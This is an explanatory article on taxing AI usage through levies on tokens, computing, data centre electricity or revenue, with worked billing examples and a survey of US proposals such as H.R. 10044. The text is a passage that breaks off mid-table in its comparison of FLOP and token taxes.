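# Taxing AI Use: Levies on Tokens and Computing as a Source of Revenue and a Tool for Safety

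## How AI use is measured and sold, and how usage taxes work

A usage levy on artificial intelligence is a tax or fee that grows with the amount of AI that someone runs or buys, just as fuel duty grows with the number of litres bought. A tax on the profits of AI companies is due only when they make a profit, regardless of how much people use their models. Supporters of usage levies want to raise revenue, above all to replace taxes on wages if AI takes over paid work. They also want to improve safety by slowing the use of powerful models, steering it, or giving governments some information about it. American lawmakers are now debating several kinds of tax on AI companies and data centres.

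### Tokens and the bill

A model company first trains a model, a long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. For a language model, software cuts the customer's text into chunks called tokens. The model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. Each new token takes a pass through the whole network, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) stresses that this is a physical event in which chips draw electricity and give off heat. Sellers have a reason to meter a model's output because each extra answer costs them money, while an extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing.

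OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters of English and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. One weakness of the token as a unit of tax is that the same text can have different token counts in different models, and counts also vary by language.

Bills list tokens by type. Input tokens are what the customer sends, including questions, documents and instructions. Output tokens are what the model generates. Cached input tokens are input that the provider has already processed and kept, such as a long contract that a lawyer asks twenty questions about in a row. Providers charge much less for these because they can reuse the earlier work. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI does not show them to the customer but bills them as output, and they can make up most of the charge. A sample usage record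 in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 output tokens but can read only the other 162, roughly 120 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists much the same categories under slightly different names, and Google also converts images into tokens.

The price of a token depends on the model and how it is used. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the small GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of those prices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, customers pay half the standard rate for batch jobs, which can wait, and double for fast mode. OpenAI charges for some services in other units. Live voice costs five cents a minute, for example, and web searches cost $10 per thousand.

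Most consumers don't pay these rates. According to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), AI companies still tend to offer ordinary users a flat subscription, while they increasingly charge businesses and developers by the token. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, annualises the two kinds of revenue separately. It multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by consumption by 13, then adds twelve times the monthly subscription income, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

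A subscriber who pays a monthly fee pays nothing extra for one more question, and a percentage tax on the fee would not change that. A tax per token would fall first on the company, which would owe more for each heavy user and would have to raise the fee, cap usage or absorb the cost.

### From the chip to the user

There are several companies between the hardware and the user. The chip owner's processors run in a data centre that the compute provider owns or rents out. A large cloud company such as Amazon is usually both chip owner and compute provider. The model company trains a model and sells access to it, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The application seller builds a product on the model, such as a contract-review tool for law firms.

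The lawyer who uses that tool may never see a token count. Typically, the law firm pays the application seller per seat, the seller pays the model company per token, and the model company pays the compute provider for chip time, so three companies are charged for the same inference in three different units.

Real companies' roles overlap more than this sketch suggests. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Anthropic earned that amount from metered usage and subscriptions in the first half of 2026. It has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also resell its models, and Amazon and Google own stakes in it. Levies on compute providers and on sellers of AI would thus reach some of the same firms, in different roles. There are also intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access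 to hundreds of models through a single interface. According to Michigan Public, one dataset of OpenRouter traffic covers 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026 and represents around 2% of monthly global AI usage.

A legislature has to choose where in this chain to impose the tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable for the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With a sales tax, the shopper is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would have the compute provider check the token count and report the tax due, because it runs the model on the model company's behalf.

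Some inference involves no sale. AI developers run their own models for research (internal use). Anyone with suitable hardware can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it themselves (self-hosting). Neither produces a bill for tokens that a tax office could use to calculate a tax.

### One invoice, two taxes

An excise is a tax on a particular good, service or activity, such as tobacco or gambling, whereas a general sales tax or value added tax falls on most of what people buy. Most versions of a usage levy on AI are excises. An excise can be specific, meaning a fixed sum per unit, such as 50 cents per million tokens, or ad valorem, meaning a percentage of the price. Irwin and colleagues choose an ad valorem token tax, so a 10% rate would add ten cents to a $1 bill for tokens. A compute tax would instead be based on the amount of computing,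 measured in chip-hours or in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations that a chip performs.

In this example, a firm uses Claude Fable 5.2 for a month and pays the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The quantities are made up. The firm's bill is calculated by multiplying the tokens of each type by their rate and adding up the results, the same method OpenAI sets out for its own customers.

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Charge |
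|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | $8.00 | $800 |
| Cached input | 500 | $0.20 | $100 |
| Output | 60 | $40.00 | $2,400 |
| Total | 660 | | $3,300 |

An ad valorem levy of 10% adds $330 to the bill. A specific levy of 50 cents per million tokens, charged on 660 million tokens, also adds $330 because the example uses rates chosen to raise the same amount. But the two levies fall mainly on different lines of the invoice. Output accounts for $240 of the ad valorem levy. Cached input accounts for $250 of the specific levy, which adds 50 cents per million tokens to a price of 20 cents.

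Now suppose every price halves, as token costs did between December 2024 and December 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain reported in Fortune (2026). Over the same period, token consumption grew by 450%, to five and a half times the starting level. Bain's analysts attributed the growth to companies moving to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to AI agents, which take on more complex tasks and use more tokens per query. The last row of the next table applies that growth to the same firm.

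| | Bill before tax | Levy of 10% | Levy of 50 cents per million | Specific levy as share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | $3,300 | $330 | $330 | 10% |
| Prices halve, use unchanged | $1,650 | $165 | $330 | 20% |
| Prices halve, use rises 5.5-fold | $9,075 | $907.50 | $1,815 | 20% |

Revenue from the ad valorem levy follows spending, and revenue from the specific levy follows the token count. If legislators leave a specific rate unchanged while prices fall, the tax rises relative to the price without a vote to increase it. Under an ad valorem levy, the tax on each token falls with its price, which weakens any discouragement to use. The two levies also differ when prices are stable. A batch job and a fast-mode job with identical token counts owe the same specific tax, but at OpenAI's rates the fast job owes four times as much under an ad valorem levy.

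So far the example has added the whole tax to the firm's bill. In practice sellers and buyers share it, and pass-through is the share that reaches buyers as a higher price. If pass-through of the $330 specific levy is complete, the firm pays $3,630 and Anthropic keeps its $3,300. If it is one half, the firm pays $3,465 and Anthropic keeps $3,135. Faivre and Cen say the split depends on the structure of the market and on elasticity, meaning how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. A buyer who can easily switch to something untaxed will not bear much of the tax. The split does not depend on which side is named as the taxpayer.

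### Revenue and safety

Proposals to raise revenue by taxing automation are much older than language models. In 1940, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney introduced a bill in the US Senate to tax automation, and in 2017 Bill Gates argued for a "robot tax" in an interview. South Korea passed what commentators called the first robot tax that same year, though the law only reduced a tax break for investment in automation. The economic case, as Irwin and colleagues restate it, is that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital, so a firm can save tax by replacing a worker with a machine even if the machine is no better at the job. Reformers proposed to correct this imbalance by raising corporate tax, charging firms for layoffs due to automation, or refusing deductions for investment in it. But nobody could clearly distinguish a robot from an ordinary machine. Taxing AI services offered a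 way to avoid this problem, because their sellers already count what they sell. More recent work on public finance, which Faivre and Cen trace back to the robot-tax debate, therefore considers taxes on tokens, computing and AI services.

The safety aim draws on the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when an activity harms outsiders and its price does not include that harm. One example was factory smoke. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If another million tokens of some use did 30 cents of harm to third parties, the right tax would be 30 cents, and buyers would go ahead only where the use was worth more to them than its price plus the harm. Faivre and Cen list security vulnerabilities and catastrophic risk among the harms of AI that such a tax might address. They concede that the harm from one more unit is often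 hard to estimate, and a tax set too low leaves part of it unpriced.

Unlike a ban, a tax also lets a company pay the charge as a fee and carry on for as long as doing so is profitable. Faivre and Cen observe that this is an objection only to the tax's corrective purpose of reducing the activity, because the government still collects its money. But the corrective and revenue aims conflict. A levy raises its rate multiplied by whatever use remains after people have reacted to it, so a tax that succeeds in shrinking an activity also shrinks its own revenue.

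An example with invented numbers shows the conflict between raising revenue and reducing AI use. Suppose that each dollar of tax per million tokens cuts the firm's use by a tenth of its original 660 million tokens. A $1 levy leaves 594 million tokens and raises $594. A $5 levy leaves 330 million and raises $1,650, the maximum. A $9 levy leaves only 66 million and again raises $594, and at $10 both use and revenue fall to zero. A finance ministry would have no reason to prefer $9 to $1, but someone who wanted less AI use would, because the firm would use one-ninth as many tokens.

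How sharply raising revenue conflicts with reducing use depends on how buyers respond. If they hardly react, the revenue is dependable but the tax does almost nothing to reduce use. Rapid growth can also hide the conflict for years. In Bain's figures, the number of tokens grew 5.5-fold in a year. At that rate, a levy that cut use by a fifth would still apply to 4.4 times as many tokens as the year before. Receipts would rise sharply, and the reduction would be visible only by comparison with what use would have been without the levy.

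A usage levy can have safety benefits even if people don't use less AI. It produces records of who sold how much, and its proceeds can pay for oversight, which Faivre and Cen count as one of the three main reasons to tax AI. But a safety regulator that depended on the levy would have an incentive not to discourage AI use, because it would lose income whenever it persuaded companies to run their models less.

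## The proposals: who would pay, on what and at what rate

American lawmakers who want to tax AI have many options besides a usage levy. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options largely by who would pay: data centre operators, chip importers and exporters, companies that trade in data, AI companies and their business customers, employers who automate, and businesses and wealthy people in general. Number 17 is a token tax. Most of the others, such as a wealth tax or a charge on layoffs, would not grow with the amount of AI that people use. Some data centre taxes would roughly track use, because a centre that runs more inference draws more electricity and usually earns more.

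Ramzanali also points out that the ordinary corporate income tax brings in little from the leading model companies because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit and so don't pay it. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that revenue would shrink if AI displaced workers.

### Figures from executives and candidates

In an early proposal from 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it "in some way". Amodei acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest but called it a reasonable solution, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

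Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would willingly pay a 10% surcharge on the tokens it uses, with the proceeds going into a reserve for displaced workers. The investor Mark Cuban prefers a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens and would exempt open-source models and models that people run locally. Bill Gates, who called for a robot tax in 2017, endorsed taxing tokens as well in August 2026. Osmonbekov quotes Gates's complaint that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

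Candidates for office also took up the idea. Tom Steyer, a billionaire former hedge fund manager, made a token tax part of his campaign for governor of California. Common Dreams reported that big technology companies would pay a fraction of a cent for every unit of data they process, and that the money would go into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund to pay for jobs. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who sought a US Senate seat, also proposed a fee.

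The next table applies these rates to the firm from the earlier example, which pays $3,300 a month for 660 million tokens, on the assumption that sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers. It includes H.R. 10044, the only token tax introduced as a bill in Congress.

| Proposal | Rate | Added to the $3,300 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | $99 |
| Weinberg | 10% of spending on tokens | $330 |
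| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Under $330 |
| Steyer | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | Depends on the unit and the fraction |
| H.R. 10044 | 3% of receipts or 2% of the tokens' market value, whichever is higher | $99 |

Weinberg and Cuban end up close together only at current prices, since Cuban's specific tax would not fall if tokens became cheaper.

Steyer's wording leaves the rate almost entirely open, since a "fraction of a cent" could mean a hundredth of a cent or Cuban's ceiling of 0.00005 cents per token. If the unit were a single token, a tax of a hundredth of a cent would add $66,000 to the firm's $3,300 bill. To be workable, Steyer's tax would need either a unit far larger than a token or a rate far below a hundredth of a cent.

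### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has worked the idea out in the most detail. He first sketched it in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) as a tax on the number of tokens and the computing power that companies use to train and run models. AI providers would pay it, at a higher rate for AI used by big corporations than by individuals. He argued that the tax would bring in money even if employers fired workers before AI companies made a profit, and that it would offset the payroll tax employers save when they automate a job. He answered the objection that the tax would slow the adoption of AI by saying that this was partly the point, since a delay would give workers time to adapt.

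On 6 August 2026, Casar introduced the bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. By then, revenue had replaced computing power as the second measure.

PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, sets out the mechanics. The tax would apply to certain firms that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Each year a firm would calculate two amounts:

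1. The token amount is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens that the firm processed.
2. The transaction amount is 3% of what the firm received for AI services, plus 3% of the value of certain dealings with affiliated companies.

The firm would owe the larger of the two amounts. Fair market value ordinarily means the price an independent buyer and seller would agree on, so both amounts are ad valorem, like the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose.

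In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the double calculation guards against companies that might redefine a token to pay less. But a tax on market value already protects against that. If a company made its tokens twice as long, it would process half as many, each worth twice as much, so the 2% tax would raise the same amount. The double calculation is more useful against a company that reports low receipts.

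V is the market value of the tokens, and R is the receipts, including the affiliated dealings. The token amount, 0.02V, is larger than 0.03R when R is less than two thirds of V. The next table shows a company whose tokens have a market value of $900 million.

| Reported receipts | 3% of receipts | 2% of market value | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $27 million | $18 million | $27 million |
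| $600 million | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| $300 million | $9 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Nothing | Nothing | $18 million | $18 million |

A company that sells its tokens at the market price would therefore pay a 3% tax on revenue, the same rate that Amodei suggested, and the token calculation would not change what it owes. The token amount sets a minimum tax. A company could still reduce its tax from $27 million to $18 million, but no lower, by moving receipts out of AI services, for example by including a model in an office software package and attributing the price to the other software.

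Subscriptions could also trigger the floor, because heavy users may consume tokens worth far more than their monthly fee. But the comparison covers everything the company sells in a year. Suppose a company sells $600 million of metered tokens at market prices and $300 million of subscriptions. The token amount would be larger only if all its tokens were worth more than $1,350 million, so the subscribers' tokens would have to be worth more than $750 million, or two and a half times what the subscribers paid.

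The tax owed on tokens that nobody bought separately would depend heavily on how officials valued them. Even on OpenAI's price list, the same tokens cost four times as much in fast mode as in a batch job. The Treasury, working with the Commerce and Labor departments, would write the rules and could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

Accounts of the bill conflict on whether it would cover internal use. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the first measure as the value of the tokens that companies sell, which would exclude internal use. PolicyRisk describes it as tokens processed, and the long title in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to a tax on "token usage". Both phrases are broad enough to include a developer's own research. The transaction amount would not include such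 research, because no money changes hands, unless one company in a group supplied another and the rule on affiliates applied.

Even on the broader reading, a developer could use a good deal of AI internally without paying more tax. If it sells $600 million of tokens at market prices, its transaction amount is $18 million. If it also uses $300 million worth of tokens internally, its token amount is 2% of $900 million, also $18 million, so its tax doesn't change. Internal use raises the tax only when it is worth more than half of the developer's outside sales. This matters for safety as well as revenue because developers use their own models to build the next ones.

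For open-weight models, Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys the model instead of the developer, but only if the company uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank would owe tax if it replaced its call-centre staff with a downloaded model, but not if it used the model to offer a new service. The bill also excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Cuban would exempt open-source models even when companies use them to reduce workforce costs.

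#### Rates that follow unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both rise when it is higher. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them. The two-thirds threshold in the example is the token rate divided by the transaction rate, so it changes at higher unemployment unless the two rates rise in proportion.

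Casar presents the link as a way to make revenue grow if AI causes job losses. But U-4 does not distinguish between causes of unemployment, so a recession that began in the housing market would also raise the tax on AI. If AI held down wages or cut people's hours without putting many out of work, the rate would stay where it started. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study effects such as lower pay and fewer hours.

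Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in Casar's announcement that the tax will raise little if the predicted job losses never come. That is true of the rate increases but not necessarily of the whole tax, because the 3% rate applies even when unemployment is low, and AI companies' sales could keep growing without mass layoffs.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, modelled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. States, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to create jobs in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training. Casar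 prefers jobs to cash payments and considers retraining alone inadequate.

### Taxes on data centres

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the data centres where models run. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, would end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. It would also impose an excise on the gross receipts of data centre operators in the United States, meaning all the money they take in before subtracting costs. The staff propose a "low single-digit rate" but do not give an exact figure.

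The staff's definition of a taxable data centre starts with any facility that primarily contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, including centres that store photographs or stream films. This is wider than the description in Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026), which says the tax targets data centres that mainly handle AI. The staff would exclude internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to the cloud giants. For all but the largest companies, they would also exempt the share of a centre's assets that dates from before 2024. Under this exemption, a centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax.

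When a company runs its own AI in its own data centre, it has no receipts from the centre to tax. Wyden's staff would therefore set a minimum taxable amount, equal to the centre's costs plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The costs would include rent, wages, electricity and part of the cost of buildings and equipment. The company would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

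Suppose, using invented numbers, that a centre has $100 million of such costs in a year, the margin is 20% and the tax rate is 2%. The deemed receipts are $120 million and the tax is $2.4 million, even if the company sells nothing. Unlike the floor in H.R. 10044, this one applies from the first dollar of internal computing. The tax is meant for very large companies. The staff suggest that it could cover operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and centres that do over half their work for a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services.

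The white paper covers data centres in space but defers the question of how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours treating all industries alike, object that key definitions are missing and that the tax would be hard to administer without them.

Andrea Salinas, also an Oregon Democrat, would tax electricity. Her Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. A centre that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and owe $8.76 million. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Salinas projects $1.76 billion in annual revenue, which implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. The money could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous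 waste clean-up and infrastructure. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has also called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres consume.

Virginia has gone further than Congress and enacted a tax. In 2026, after months of budget negotiations, its lawmakers imposed an excise on data centre electricity, the first in the country according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The same deal kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, so Virginia still subsidises building the data centres whose electricity it now taxes.

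### Attempts to forbid AI taxes

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has published one to limit taxes on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*. It would prohibit any "discriminatory tax", including a tax on AI products that does not also apply to equivalent software without AI, and a higher rate for AI subscriptions than for other software subscriptions. It would separately ban taxes on the computing power behind AI systems. States also could not tax AI services as telecommunications unless they taxed similar software the same way.

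A state that adopted the model act could not impose Steyer's token tax, but it could still extend its sales tax to all software subscriptions, including AI, at a single rate. An electricity tax on all data centres would probably be allowed, because the ban covers taxes that apply specifically to computing power for AI. An electricity tax on AI data centres alone would likely conflict with the ban, since ALEC counts energy consumption among the measures of computing power.

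ALEC argues that taxes should be neutral between technologies, so that they do not distort the market or hold back innovation. Casar also wants equal treatment, but he compares AI with a worker, whose wages are subject to payroll tax, while ALEC compares it with other software. A token tax can bring the tax treatment of AI closer to that of labour but further from that of other software, such as spreadsheets. Which comparison matters more depends on whether AI mostly replaces workers or other software, which probably varies by use.

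The model act would not stop H.R. 10044, because a state cannot limit Congress's taxing power. ALEC instead has the adopting state call on Congress to ban discriminatory federal taxes on AI. The title of another House bill, the AI Tax Integrity Act (H.R. 9501), could refer to such a ban or just as easily to a measure against tax avoidance.

### Where the proposals stand

Two other Senate bills propose AI taxes, though neither is clearly a usage levy. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. According to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026), only the largest technology companies would pay its new taxes on AI and digital advertising, which would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI,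 Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in those companies and would not depend on later use of their models.

| Proposal | Status as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, Weinberg, Cuban and Gates | Public suggestions |
| Steyer and McMorrow | Campaign proposals |
| H.R. 10044 (Casar) | Introduced 6 August; referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means |
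| Data centre receipts tax (Wyden) | White paper of 6 August; comments due by 31 August, draft bill text promised for the autumn |
| H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | Introduced in August |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Introduced in September |
| Virginia's electricity excise | Enacted |
| ALEC model act | Template, without force until a state adopts it |
| H.R. 9501, AI Tax Integrity Act | Introduced 29 June; referred to Ways and Means |

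H.R. 10044 gained a fourth sponsor, Ro Khanna of California, on 20 August. PolicySoup's *AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026* (2026) shows that H.R. 9501 is also still in committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Proposals to tax AI would face a more favourable Congress. According to the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, Democrats are retaking control of both the House and the Senate, which opens several new federal tax issues for 2027. A new tax would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In June 2026 Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss possible federal stakes in them. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, said that same month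 that a nationwide struggle for entry-level jobs that people could connect to AI, and strong profits at the AI companies, could win over lawmakers who saw no urgency.

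## What to tax: tokens, computing operations, electricity or revenue

The rates in these proposals mean little until legislators decide whether to tax tokens, FLOPs, chip-hours, electricity or revenue. All five tend to grow with AI use, but a seller can easily reduce some of them without changing what the customer gets.

| Unit | Who already records it | What it follows most closely | How a seller could shrink it |
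|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Model companies, for billing | Volume of text read and written | Use longer tokens, resend less text |
| FLOPs | Nobody for billing, though compute providers can estimate them | Computing work and, loosely, capability | Make the model more efficient |
| Chip-hours | Compute providers, for billing | Cost of hardware | Use faster chips, serve more customers per chip |
| Electricity | Utilities | Energy use and strain on the grid | Improve chips and cooling, generate power on site |
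| Revenue | Company accountants | What buyers will pay | Bundle AI with other products, give it away |

Some of these reductions save resources. Better cooling, for example, cuts a data centre's electricity use, which is a success if the tax is meant to save energy. Others, such as bundling a model with office software, only change how revenue is recorded. None of the units measures risk, since a request for help with a cyberattack can take fewer tokens and less power than a summary of a novel.

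### How one text gets different token counts

Casar argues that the token is a workable unit because AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a research group, doubts that tokens are well defined enough to tax. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). According to Leddy, H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data. On its own, that phrase could describe a single letter or a whole paragraph.

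A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. Developers build the vocabulary from sample text, so that common strings become single tokens and rare ones break into several. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared seven current tokenizers on the same 1,997 English news sentences. The one behind Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models produced 84,000 tokens, while the others each produced 52,000 to 54,000. A fixed tax per token would therefore be roughly 60% higher on those Claude models for processing the same sentences.

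Token counts also change between versions of one product. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it kept the list price per token but introduced a tokenizer that produces about 30% more tokens from the same input. Willison called this effectively a 30% price increase. A fixed tax per token and a percentage tax on the bill would both have risen by about 30% for that input.

The differences between languages are larger. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The next table gives token counts relative to the English version under the same tokenizer. A dash marks scripts that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, can't properly represent.

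| Language | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Tucano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1.47 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.84 | – |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 2.97 | – |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 7.69 | – |

Portuguese needs more tokens than English under most tokenizers but a third fewer under Tucano, so the sample text matters at least as much as the language. Serval tested this by training tokenizers that differed only in how much French their sample text contained. A French text took 81% to 83% more tokens than its English counterpart when the sample contained no French, and 17% more when a quarter of the sample was French.

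Ratios of this kind can make a tokenizer look better than it is if it handles English badly, as *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) points out. On Claude, French needs 45% more tokens than English, which is about average for the tokenizers Serval tested, but the French news text takes 122,000 tokens on Claude and 71,000 on the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of models' performance in many languages, finds that the choice of tokenizer alone can change the cost of text in a single language by a factor of four to six.

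Taxing characters instead of tokens would narrow these gaps without closing them. Serval's French translation has 18% more characters than the English original.

Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and would set separate rates for model families. Differences between tokenizers worry them little, because a token tax would push companies towards tokenizers that produce fewer tokens, which would save energy. They are more concerned about differences between languages and would set a separate standard rate for each. On Câmara's figures, the rate per token for Amharic would need to be about a seventh of the English rate with OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer and a tenth with the 2023 one. Officials would also have to decide how to tax mixed languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports that, with the 2023 tokenizer, Hindi takes 4.78 times as many tokens as English, but Hinglish,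 a mixture of the two, takes only 1.36 times as many.

A percentage tax charges every customer the same share of the bill without such a table. Amharic speakers would still pay more tax than English speakers for the same content, but in proportion to what they already pay for the tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) estimates that switching text in N'Ko, a West African script, from OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer to Google's Gemma 4 cuts the cost of a service from $1,629,700 to $175,000, almost entirely because Gemma's tokens are cheaper. A 10% tax would fall from $162,970 to $17,500, while a specific tax would hardly change.

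### Images, caches and agents

Images have token counts too, but the number depends on how the company chooses to divide the picture. A specific token tax would need one conversion rule for images and another for live voice billed by the minute, or it would miss both.

A tax on the tokens a model "processes" may or may not cover cached input, which the provider has already processed. Exempting cached tokens would cut the specific tax on the first section's invoice from $330 to $80. Whether input counts as cached also depends on technical details that customers rarely notice. According to *No More Cheap Claude*, Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, and a change early in a prompt forces the system to process everything after it again. If a lawyer takes a half-hour break before asking another question about the same contract, the contract might count as fresh input.

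Agents multiply the count because they work in many steps, and their software commonly sends the model the whole history again at each step. Suppose the history grows by 5,000 tokens per step, as in a simulation by Serval. At step *n* the model reads 5,000 × *n* tokens, so a job of *N* steps takes

5,000 × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2 input tokens.

A ten-step job uses 275,000 tokens and a forty-step job uses 4.1 million, about fifteen times as many for four times the steps. The history is only 200,000 tokens long after forty steps, but the model rereads it at every step, and each reading adds to the count. A seller could cut the count sharply by summarising the history every few steps, often without the user noticing.

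When providers charge a higher rate for long prompts, a percentage tax can widen the gap between users of different languages more than a specific tax would. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 on longer ones. In Serval's simulation, an agent working in French passes that limit at step 29 and one working in English at step 41. Between those steps, each French prompt has 1.41 times as many tokens as the English one but costs 2.8 times as much.

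Sellers could also stop billing by the token. Câmara, whose company builds language models, intends to charge by licence, by installed capacity or by completed task. The company would presumably still count tokens internally, but its invoices would not show them.

### Does a token tax follow displaced work better than a FLOP tax?

A model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses on each token, so processing *T* tokens with *P* parameters per token takes roughly 2 × *P* × *T* operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 200 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. This approximation leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Nobody bills by the operation, but Irwin and colleagues note that the large cloud companies already log how much computing their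 customers use, and a tax office could use those logs to estimate the number of operations.

Governments already use FLOPs to classify AI models. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, both set thresholds for the number of operations used in training, as a sign of a model's capability and risk. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports that Bernie Sanders's bill also uses training compute to help define which companies owe its one-time tax. A tax on inference would instead add up the operations used for every answer, and a large total could come from one powerful model or from millions of uses of a small one.

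Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax might be easier to audit, but they argue against it mainly because FLOPs are an unstable measure of the work that AI displaces. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 output tokens, using F operations. If the developer improves the model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with F/2 operations, the token tax stays the same but the FLOP tax halves, even though the website replaces as much human work as before.

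The argument holds for a tax of a fixed sum per token. But Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on a percentage of the bill, and cheaper computing tends to make tokens cheaper. Suppose customers order a million such websites at $50 per million output tokens and pay $50,000 in total. Legislators have set each of three taxes to raise $5,000.

| | FLOP tax | Fixed sum per token | 10% of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
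| Before the improvement | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Half the operations, same price | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
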